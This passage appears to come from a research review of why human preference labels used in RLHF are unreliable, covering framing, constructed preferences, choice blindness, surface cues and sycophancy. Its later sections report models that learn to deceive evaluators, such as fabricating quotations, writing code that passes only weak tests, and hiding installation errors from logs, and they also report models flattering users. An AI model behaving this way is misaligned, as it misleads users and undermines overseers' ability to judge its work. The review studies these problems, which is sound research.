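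Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down too little. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student at length about his answers. Three times in a row, he had chosen a near-certain 400 points over a smaller chance of 1,600. He had also priced the riskier bet higher all three times, at 500, 650 and 550 points, against a steady 400 for the other. He said he was satisfied with both his choices and his prices. Each method gave a consistent answer, and there seems to be no further fact about which bet he really preferred.

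In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic describes economists' attempts to eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the effect, with special incentives, an option to declare indifference and economists running the sessions, but the reversals persisted. They eventually disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that raters rarely face. Slovic concludes that people often build a preference on the spot, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar, using whatever considerations the task makes prominent.

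Slovic also gives an example that doesn't involve gambling. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their figures implied a choice of the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that, when choosing, people give extra weight to whichever quality they consider most important. If the same holds for chatbot answers, side-by-side comparisons may exaggerate how much people care about that quality.

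Wording can reverse preferences too. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 of them and a programme with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, and 72% chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. They read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and only 22% chose it.

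The Bradley-Terry formula turns the first group's answers into a score gap of 0.94 in favour of the certain option and the second group's into a gap of 1.27 against it. More labels would make each figure more precise but would not bring the two closer together. This is systematic error as defined in the first section, except that nobody can say which wording produces it.

### Inconsistent scores in two AI datasets

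Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two datasets from AI research. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants described what they wanted from AI and scored chatbot answers. The dataset links each score to a participant, and participants got no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so the scores should reflect their own standards. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 US raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Because they rated prompts, their scores are only indirect evidence of preferences between answers.

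Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity in meaning to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had dealt with. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

The PRISM figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The person had scored the same answer to the same prompt in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In nearly all the others, the prompt was the same but the answer was different, which is a good reason to give a different score. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. It was 55% in a wider search covering about 44,000 PRISM pairs.

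For a cleaner test, they narrowed the 136 pairs to the 44 that matched on prompt, answer and model, then sorted these by apparent cause.

| Apparent cause | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
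| Confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

It seems unlikely that any one opinion of "Hi there! How can I help you today?" would justify all three scores, though the rater may have been comparing it with other models' replies, since PRISM participants often scored several at once. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these pairs for being inconsistent, so, as they acknowledge, the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

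The sorting also relied on judgement, because Ghafouri and colleagues could not observe whether a rater had a preference. Instead, they judged whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about that kind of content. They classified all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, and they present this as support for their categories. But the result was almost guaranteed, because they considered the type of content, among other things, when sorting. They also concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

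The paper argues that these failures are common in the value judgements that matter most for alignment. Its 44 pairs can't show that, because only four involved ethical or political content, and failures on subjects such as greetings matter little for alignment.

Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of differently worded PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent and compared each rater's two scores. The scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a version that used different technical terms.

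The average score for each prompt shows which of these differences matter. Two of the prompts asked how to find security flaws in an app, and 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Yet the prompts averaged 48 and 49, so the differences cancelled out, as random errors would. The two reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so the differences there leaned one way, and adding more raters would not have removed the gap. The wording may have swayed raters who had no fixed view, or the requests may not have been equivalent. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and one of the reactor requests mentions ignoring alarms.

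Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, and they conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency.

For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently, without using repeated questions. They took the variance of a rater's scores within a topic, such as self-harm, and divided it by the average variance in random sets of the same rater's scores:

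$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance within the topic}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the same size}}.$$

A rater who gives a harm score of 90 to every prompt about weapons and 20 to every prompt about money has an inconsistency of zero. Another rater, who gives 10 to a question about the history of gunpowder and 90 to a request for bomb-making instructions, and draws similar distinctions within every other topic, has an inconsistency of about 1. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but he may be reading the prompts more carefully. People who judge by topic would also tend to rate mild questions on alarming topics as harmful, which could by itself explain why raters with low inconsistency gave higher harm scores.

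The 18.6% comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 changed verdict when the simulation drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when it drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to add the two together, and removing the inconsistent raters alone would have changed about 11% of verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered data, and they call the effect on reward models an open question.

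### Raters who did not notice a swapped answer

An experiment by Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the first premise in a different way. It adapted earlier studies of "choice blindness", in which people chose between two faces, experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with only the chosen answer and had to explain their choice in writing. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading saying that the participant had selected it.

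Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never mentioned one. One participant, asked to compare two explanations of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. When shown the other, which stated that Lucifer is itself a planet, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Participants who did not notice the swap may still have had a preference, because noticing it also depends on memory. Someone can have a good reason for choosing one of two flats and later forget which had the larger kitchen. Wu therefore used language models to sort the written explanations by which answer they fitted, then reviewed the results by hand. Of the 182 explanations that did not mention the swap, 69 (38%) matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, 42 (23%) matched the swapped answer,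 and 71 (39%), such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match either.

The 69 explanations suggest that those participants had reasons for their choice and remembered them even while looking at the wrong text. Nine participants who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people noticed and kept quiet. Wu argues that this makes no difference to AI training, because a platform would record the same label whether or not the rater noticed. But real platforms record the choice before any explanation and do not swap the answers, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

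The 42 explanations that matched the swapped answer are better evidence of construction, because the people who gave them were defending a text they had rejected moments earlier. A fluent explanation therefore doesn't prove that a preference existed beforehand. The original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary, though, and in the Lucifer example the original choice was the better answer. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swaps changed people's later choices between faces and even their voting intentions, so some preferences evidently change quite easily.

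The pairs also seem to have been difficult. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, barely more than chance, which suggests that many of their preferences were weak to begin with. Asking the same people to choose again a few days later would have tested this more directly, but Wu leaves that to future work.

### How much an unsettled answer matters

Truly random answers dilute a preference without reversing it, just as accidental clicks do. Suppose 30% of raters have a settled preference, as in Converse's typical question, and 60% of those prefer answer A, while the other 70% of raters choose at random. A then gets $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.5$, or 53% of the votes. A still ranks above B, but the score gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.12.

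This reassurance holds only if people without a view choose A and B equally often. If 55% of them pick B, perhaps because it is longer, A's share falls to 49.5% and B ranks first, even though a clear majority of the people with a view prefer A.

One defence of constructed preferences is that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, we could reasonably say she has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula would represent as a gap of 1.1 between the scores of A and B. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. They object when it comes from wording or presentation order, or when there is no underlying preference.

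Even in the favourable case, measuring a 75-25 split requires answers from a representative range of contexts, but raters usually judge a pair once, in one interface and under one set of instructions. In the disease problem, support for the certain option is 47% when the two wordings are given equal weight, which is close to indifference, but a survey that used only one of the wordings would have found a strong preference.

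Some of the instability is surely inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the wording and the type of content. That doesn't rule out inattention for the greeting, because a person who reads serious questions carefully may still score a pleasantry without thinking. Inattention is a much weaker explanation for the students who reversed their preferences with real money at stake, after reminders of their earlier choices. The cause matters for fixing the data, because better pay and more time might help a careless rater but would do little for one who has no view.

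People seem to judge clear cases consistently. The third equivalent pair in PluriHarms consisted of two harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, and 89% of raters scored them within 15 points of each other. In the three-day retest, firm preferences held up better than slight ones. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two chatbot responses were and later saw some of the same pairs in reverse order. Individual raters were highly consistent, though different raters agreed only modestly about overall similarity. These raters were judging similarity rather than preference, but the result shows that people can judge chatbot text consistently.

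### Testing for a settled preference

Nobody knows what share of ordinary preference data comes from people with a settled view, because most datasets rarely ask the same rater the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues propose building such checks into data collection:

- Ask the same question again later. Answers that vary at random suggest a non-attitude.
- Ask an equivalent question in different words. A large shift suggests a constructed preference.
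- Show the same two answers in the opposite order. A change of choice suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts.
- Ask different questions that involve the same value. Contradictory answers suggest that the rater has no coherent position on it.

The cheapest way to check for inconsistent answers is to repeat 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't just remember their earlier answer. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers could then give less weight in training to raters who often contradict themselves. For constructed preferences, which carry some information, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question before discarding anyone's answers.

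Weighting by rater may miss much of the problem. Converse found that people tend to have firm opinions only on the few issues they care about, so the same person can be reliable on one topic and answer at random on the next. In the PluriHarms analysis, inconsistency also varied by topic. By Ghafouri and colleagues' measure, it varied over four times as much between topics as between raters, and characteristics such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of it. Twenty repeats might identify someone who answers everything at random, but they are too few to show which topics a person has views on.

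Consistent answers are also weaker evidence of a true preference than they seem. The student with the two bets would have passed any test that repeated the same question in the same form. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters who understand "helpful" differently can each apply their own meaning consistently. A rater who is misled by confident prose every time would pass all four checks.

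## Errors in judging what is good

A rater can hold a firm preference, apply it consistently and still choose the wrong answer. For example, a rater who wants the correct dose of a medicine will pick an incorrect one if it looks right to her. Such cases violate the second premise, that a rater's judgement follows her preference. These errors are easier to study than unsettled preferences, because researchers can check answers against a standard the rater already accepts, such as whether a program works.

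*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes unreliable labels to causes including gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases. Raters can also be wrong about what an AI system did or can do, and they usually rate advice before anyone knows how it turned out. Any of these causes could produce random error, such as when a rushed rater guesses. They could also produce systematic error, which is more harmful, such as when a rater trusts whichever answer sounds more confident.

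### Too little knowledge or time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people with limited time can spot a model's mistakes, and whether RLHF makes the mistakes harder to spot. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. They also saw the model's choice and an argument for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, so participants could only search for relevant parts. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

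Evaluators judged answers from a model before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model. The reward model for one was built from judgements of similar arguments, and the reward model for the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming |
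|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Increase, in percentage points | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |
| Rise in approval of all answers, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

The paper's headline increases of 24.1% and 18.3% are percentage points. In relative terms, people approved about 60% more wrong answers than before, while the models hardly improved at either task.

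People tried at least as hard when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of participants, depending on the set-up, made more errors when judging the model after RLHF, so a few gullible individuals do not explain the results.

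Guessing can't explain the errors either. With the task-specific reward model, people gave the wrong verdict on 58.5% of reading items, up from 42.9% before RLHF. They would have been wrong on about 50% if they had ignored the arguments and tossed a coin, which suggests that the errors were systematic.

The untrained reading model's errors were often easy to notice because it defended one answer and then chose the other, or cited irrelevant evidence. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it made up quotations with figures on the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a participant cited the figures as proof that the answer was right. The trained programming model wrote programs that passed the few simple tests people tend to write and were harder to read. One passed every test the participant wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.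 The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

This study did not vary the time limit, although it is often cited as evidence about time pressure. The task-specific reward model was based on judgements from people who had no time limit, so hurried labels did not teach that model to mislead. Wen and colleagues used no human labels to train the programming model, and instead rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs in roughly this way. When they rewarded models for correctness, performance improved and the remaining mistakes misled people much less often.

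The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters each. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but its remaining mistakes wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot.

Extra time does not help raters who lack the relevant knowledge. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply explained why the belief was false, and the other convincingly agreed with it. The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which were those an AI model rated more likely to be true.

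The crowdworkers were judging someone else's belief, so they had no pride to protect, and they seem to have been persuaded. But Sharma and colleagues deliberately made the task difficult by using a reward model to pick the most appealing of 4,096 attempts at each false reply and not letting the crowdworkers look anything up. The result is therefore better evidence of how non-experts cope with skilled persuasion than of how often ordinary chatbot answers fool them.

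### Confidence, length and other surface cues

Raters who cannot check an answer still have to choose, and they can see at a glance how fluent, long or confident it is. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo ran an early controlled study of how such cues affect raters, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They had models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and secretly added an instruction to each request. The instruction was to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain as if the topic were unfamiliar, to use complex language, or to use simple language.

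One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error and used their judgments as expert labels.

Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also marked factual errors more often in cautious answers than in answers written without any special instruction, but the experts found the opposite. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

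Overall quality scores also had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause and effect is unclear, because a good answer may also strike people as more assertive. The hidden instructions don't fully settle this. Cautious answers got the lowest scores, but a model told to act as if it doesn't know the topic may well give less useful answers.

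The finding about missed errors is stronger because it compares crowdworkers with people who checked the same answers more carefully. Its main weakness is that those people were the researchers, who had a hypothesis to test. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

Surface cues are sometimes useful. The experts found fewer factual errors in the complex answers, so trusting complexity would have helped in this sample, though the crowdworkers' error marks barely varied with complexity. Relying on confidence also works as long as confident answers are usually right. But a model can learn to sound confident without becoming more accurate, and confidence then no longer helps raters judge accuracy.

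Asking about accuracy separately may not avoid the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. They correctly gave the misplaced answer a lower score over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention, but they also marked it as containing more factual errors and contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall impression and let it influence their answers to specific questions.

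Another experiment compared overall quality scores with the errors that a separate group had marked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less. Raters may care more about getting an answer than about getting a true one, but a simpler explanation is that refusals are obvious, whereas false statements take work to find. The survey answers in the second section favour this simpler explanation, because people asked for truthfulness more than anything else.

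Length seems to have a similar effect. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* notes that reward models often give more weight to length, or to agreement with the user, than to factual correctness. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers because they were long, and in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer but worse answers. People may want detail, so a vote for the longer answer is a mistake only if the extra text doesn't give them what they wanted.

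### Agreement and flattery

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when this isn't warranted. To find out whether raters encourage it, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices with the others held constant.

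Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of whether raters chose it. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Other things being equal, raters also preferred truthful replies, so they seem to like both truth and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

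Agreeing with a user who is right is correct, so the case that matters for this premise is agreement with a user who is wrong. The analysis did not separate the two. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did so by having a language model judge both whether the user's claim was sound and how strongly each reply agreed with it. The model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 sampled replies. They applied this method to the same Anthropic dataset and two others.

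| Dataset | Raters | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters chose the more agreeable of two replies about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in a third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which undermines the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

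The overall figures support Bhattacharjee and colleagues, but the Chatbot Arena results are less reassuring. They measure the preference for agreement as the share of chosen replies that were more agreeable minus the share that were less agreeable. In Chatbot Arena, this margin was 14.2 percentage points when users made sound factual claims and 23.4 when they made unsound claims about morality or relationships. For such unsound claims, it was only 3.4 in the Anthropic data and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the only one of the three datasets labeled by ordinary users of an open platform rather than recruited raters. Someone who brings a real quarrel to a chatbot may be less willing than a crowdworker to hear that they behaved badly, though the datasets differ in many other ways. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not hold other qualities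 of the replies constant, so some of each margin may reflect better writing.

Experiments can better isolate the effect of agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other two, people imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single reply.

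Across the experiments, people rated the quality of endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher and were more certain that they were right after receiving them. In the live conversations, people who received endorsement were 25% more convinced that they were in the right than people who met disapproval, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In messages to the other party, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

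The high ratings weren't necessarily mistakes, since someone who wants comfort and gets it is right to rate it highly. However, participants often described the endorsing model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that some of them wanted an impartial opinion and believed they had received one. This error would hardly matter in a survey of their own feelings, but in preference data it makes agreement with the user look like good judgement.

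The comparison exaggerates how much people like flattery, because the alternative was a model that disapproved of them. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral model because people often read neutral replies as approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, told two to be mildly or strongly flattering, and gave the fourth no special instructions. On a factual test where a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly flattering one 8.7%.

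Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of these versions, and another 198 get feedback on emails. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, so they may dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy being flattered. Or the ordinary version may already have flattered them as much as they wanted.

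This is weak evidence that people reward inaccuracy. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test, while the participants discussed questions with no correct answer, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. It is reasonable to want a respectful partner for that conversation. The AI model that graded the emails also rated them about equally good whichever version people used.

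Some people do want agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked about a personal matter with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, which were unlabelled and came in random order. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Most people seem to have known what they were getting, so preference labels from this experiment would record a real preference for a pleasant conversation. The labels would mislead only if a developer used them as evidence of which assistant gives better advice.

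Whether people notice sycophancy depends on what they are doing. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots built to be more or less sycophantic, and their ratings of the two kinds differed by 2.3 standard deviations, which is a huge gap. But the questions directed their attention to sycophancy, which a busy user might overlook. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved technical problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and largely failed to notice how sycophancy affected the help they got. One participant thought the sycophantic chatbot hadn't offered alternative ideas because the participant hadn't asked open-ended questions. Another, who presumably valued reliability, had a mistaken theory about the task and rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it disagreed, when the disagreement was a sign of reliability.

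### Mistaken beliefs about the system

In the cases discussed so far, raters could see the whole answer, even if they couldn't check it. They tend to see less of what agents do. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by browsing the web, running commands or using other software, and the user typically sees a final report and perhaps a log. Even when a chatbot just searches the web before answering, the user may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the pages it read.

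Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in this situation. They suppose that the rater sees an observation $o$, such as a log, and has a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about how likely each possible course of events $s$ is, given that log. She then judges the agent by the average value of the things that could have happened:

$$G_{\text{seen}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s),$$

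where $G(s)$ is how good she would consider $s$ if she knew about it. Her values are entirely sound, and any mistake comes from her belief.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install a piece of software. It can run the installation normally, with any errors shown in the log, run it with an added instruction that hides errors, or skip it. If the installation fails with errors hidden, the log is empty, just as it would be if the agent had not tried.

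As a made-up example, suppose half of all attempts succeed, and a success is worth 6. A visible failure is worth −4, a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to repair, and doing nothing 0. An attempt is then worth 1 on average if failures are visible and 0.5 if they are hidden. The rater has to guess what an empty log means.

| What the agent does | True average value | If she thinks 20% of empty logs hide a failure | If she thinks 90% do |
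|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, with errors visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 | −4.5 |

A trusting rater gives an agent the highest marks when it hides errors, so RLHF will train the agent to hide them. Moderate suspicion is not enough to prevent this. With these numbers, a rater starts to prefer visible errors only when she thinks that 80% of empty logs hide a failure.

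Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better to the rater partly because she overestimates its work more than she would the best possible agent's. The definition concerns only the outcome, so it applies whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

A rater who is too suspicious can also reward the wrong behavior. In Lang and colleagues' second example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the agent turns on detailed reporting, which the rater finds tiresome to read. If she assumes that an empty log means the agent did nothing, she will reward it for producing pages of detail she doesn't want. They call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

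They proved that an agent trained on unlimited comparisons must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if it falls short of an ideal agent that would not itself have scored highest in training. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The result also holds for DPO, because DPO fits the same judgements.

This result concerns idealised raters, and Lang and colleagues tested it only on simulated ones in very small environments, so it does not show how often real agents behave this way. The model also makes the generous assumption that raters weigh up the possibilities sensibly and make no other systematic mistakes. Even such raters would avoid the problem entirely only if they knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly about it. That is especially hard during training, because training on a rater's labels changes how the agent behaves.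 For example, a rater may have learned from experience that empty logs are usually innocent, but this may no longer be true after another month of training.

Raters also have beliefs about what a system will be able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who sees a clip of the car following the cliff road flawlessly may prefer that road because it is faster. If the trained car will steer less precisely than the one in the clip, the inland road is the better choice, and training on the rater's label could lead the car to drive off the cliff.

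To test whether such beliefs affect labels, researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting out of its lane and crashing. A third group saw neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster and a more cautious way of driving the same route, both legal. People who had seen the crash chose the more cautious clip more often than people who had seen good driving.

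The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. Dandekar and colleagues also analysed only 46 people per group, out of 259 participants, and used only the answers those people said they were extremely confident in. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs about an agent's ability can affect labels, but it is a poor guide to the usual size of that effect.

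Two people who value speed and safety equally can give opposite labels because they expect different things of a car. Neither has made an obvious mistake, since preferring caution is sensible for someone who thinks the car is likely to crash. RLHF would nevertheless treat their disagreement as a difference in what they want.

A label based on a false belief isn't always worse for training. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal near a cliff and sometimes moved at random. When 30% or 50% of its moves were random, it did best with labels from simulated raters who knew this, while raters who assumed it had perfect control taught it to walk too close to the edge. But when only 10% of its moves were random, it scored an average of 3.1 with labels that assumed perfect control and 1.5 with labels based on its real ability.

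### Ratings given before the consequences are known

Even a well-informed rater who sees everything can only guess what an answer will lead to. The café owner rates the comments on her business plan within minutes, but may not find out how useful they were for a year. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment rated the model right after the conversation, before any apology, or the lack of one, could affect the relationship. The researchers also had to stop at that point, so they measured people's intentions but not what happened to their friendships.

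Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant every other day for three weeks, or to use no assistant. After their sessions, people with the flattering assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to follow the advice than the other groups. But over the three weeks, they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

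People who used the flattering assistant didn't spend less time with others, but it seems to have changed what they compared other people with. People felt that others understood them better than the AI did, by 0.56 points with the neutral assistant but only 0.13 points with the flattering one. This narrowing accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The flattering assistant did not offset the drop by making people feel better understood by others or show more intellectual humility.

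The 0.19-point drop is small, and someone who knew about it might still choose the flattering assistant, but participants couldn't have known. The effect appears only when researchers compare the averages of randomly assigned groups, because nobody can tell from their own life how satisfied they would have been with a different chatbot. Longer experience therefore wouldn't necessarily correct their ratings. A developer who collected a label after every session would get three weeks of labels consistently favoring the flattering assistant, all from people unaware of the drop.

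Asking people to think further ahead can change their answers. In an experiment reported in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people compared replies from ordinary models with replies from versions retrained using DPO. They favoured the ordinary models when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained versions significantly more often, though not significantly more than half the time. They were judging the same replies and still had to guess which would help them understand themselves.

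## Forced choices, unclear criteria and disagreement between raters

A rater can judge two answers well and still leave a misleading label. If the café owner finds both replies to her business plan useless but can only click A or B, the label will record one of them as better. Another rater may take "Which is more helpful?" to mean which is more comforting, when the developer meant which is more informative. In both cases, the third premise, that the label records the rater's judgement, fails.

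### Six sources of unreliable labels

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) re-examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which several studies in earlier sections used. They first checked its labels against eight leading reward models. All eight matched the label on 37% of pairs, four to seven matched it on another 37%, one to three on 19%, and none on 7%.

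They then drew 40 pairs from each of these groups, and three members of their lab judged all 160 again and explained their choices. Like Anthropic's raters, the three had no strict definition of "better", but unlike those raters, they could answer that both replies were good or both bad. The majority preferred the reply that the original rater had rejected in 25% of pairs, and called both replies bad in another 25%. Neither figure is an estimate for the whole dataset, because half of the sample came from groups that make up only about a quarter of the dataset.

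Yeh and colleagues traced the problem pairs to six sources. The last three columns give each source's share of three sets of pairs: those where no reward model agreed with the label and the lab members also disagreed with it, those where the lab members called both replies bad, and those where the lab members disagreed with one another.

| Source | Example | No model agrees | Both bad | Raters disagree |
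|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken label | A user wants date ideas besides board games, and the chosen reply suggests board games | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Subjective question | Two fair lists of things to do in San Diego, one with Legoland and one with craft beer | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | Asked for software that reads e-books aloud, one reply names programs and the other asks about budget | 6% | 25% | 29% |
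| Different thresholds | Two weak replies on meeting people in a new city, which a strict rater calls useless and a lenient one ranks | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both replies harmful | Both give tips to someone planning to rob a neighbour | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both replies false or irrelevant | Neither understands a joke about numbers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

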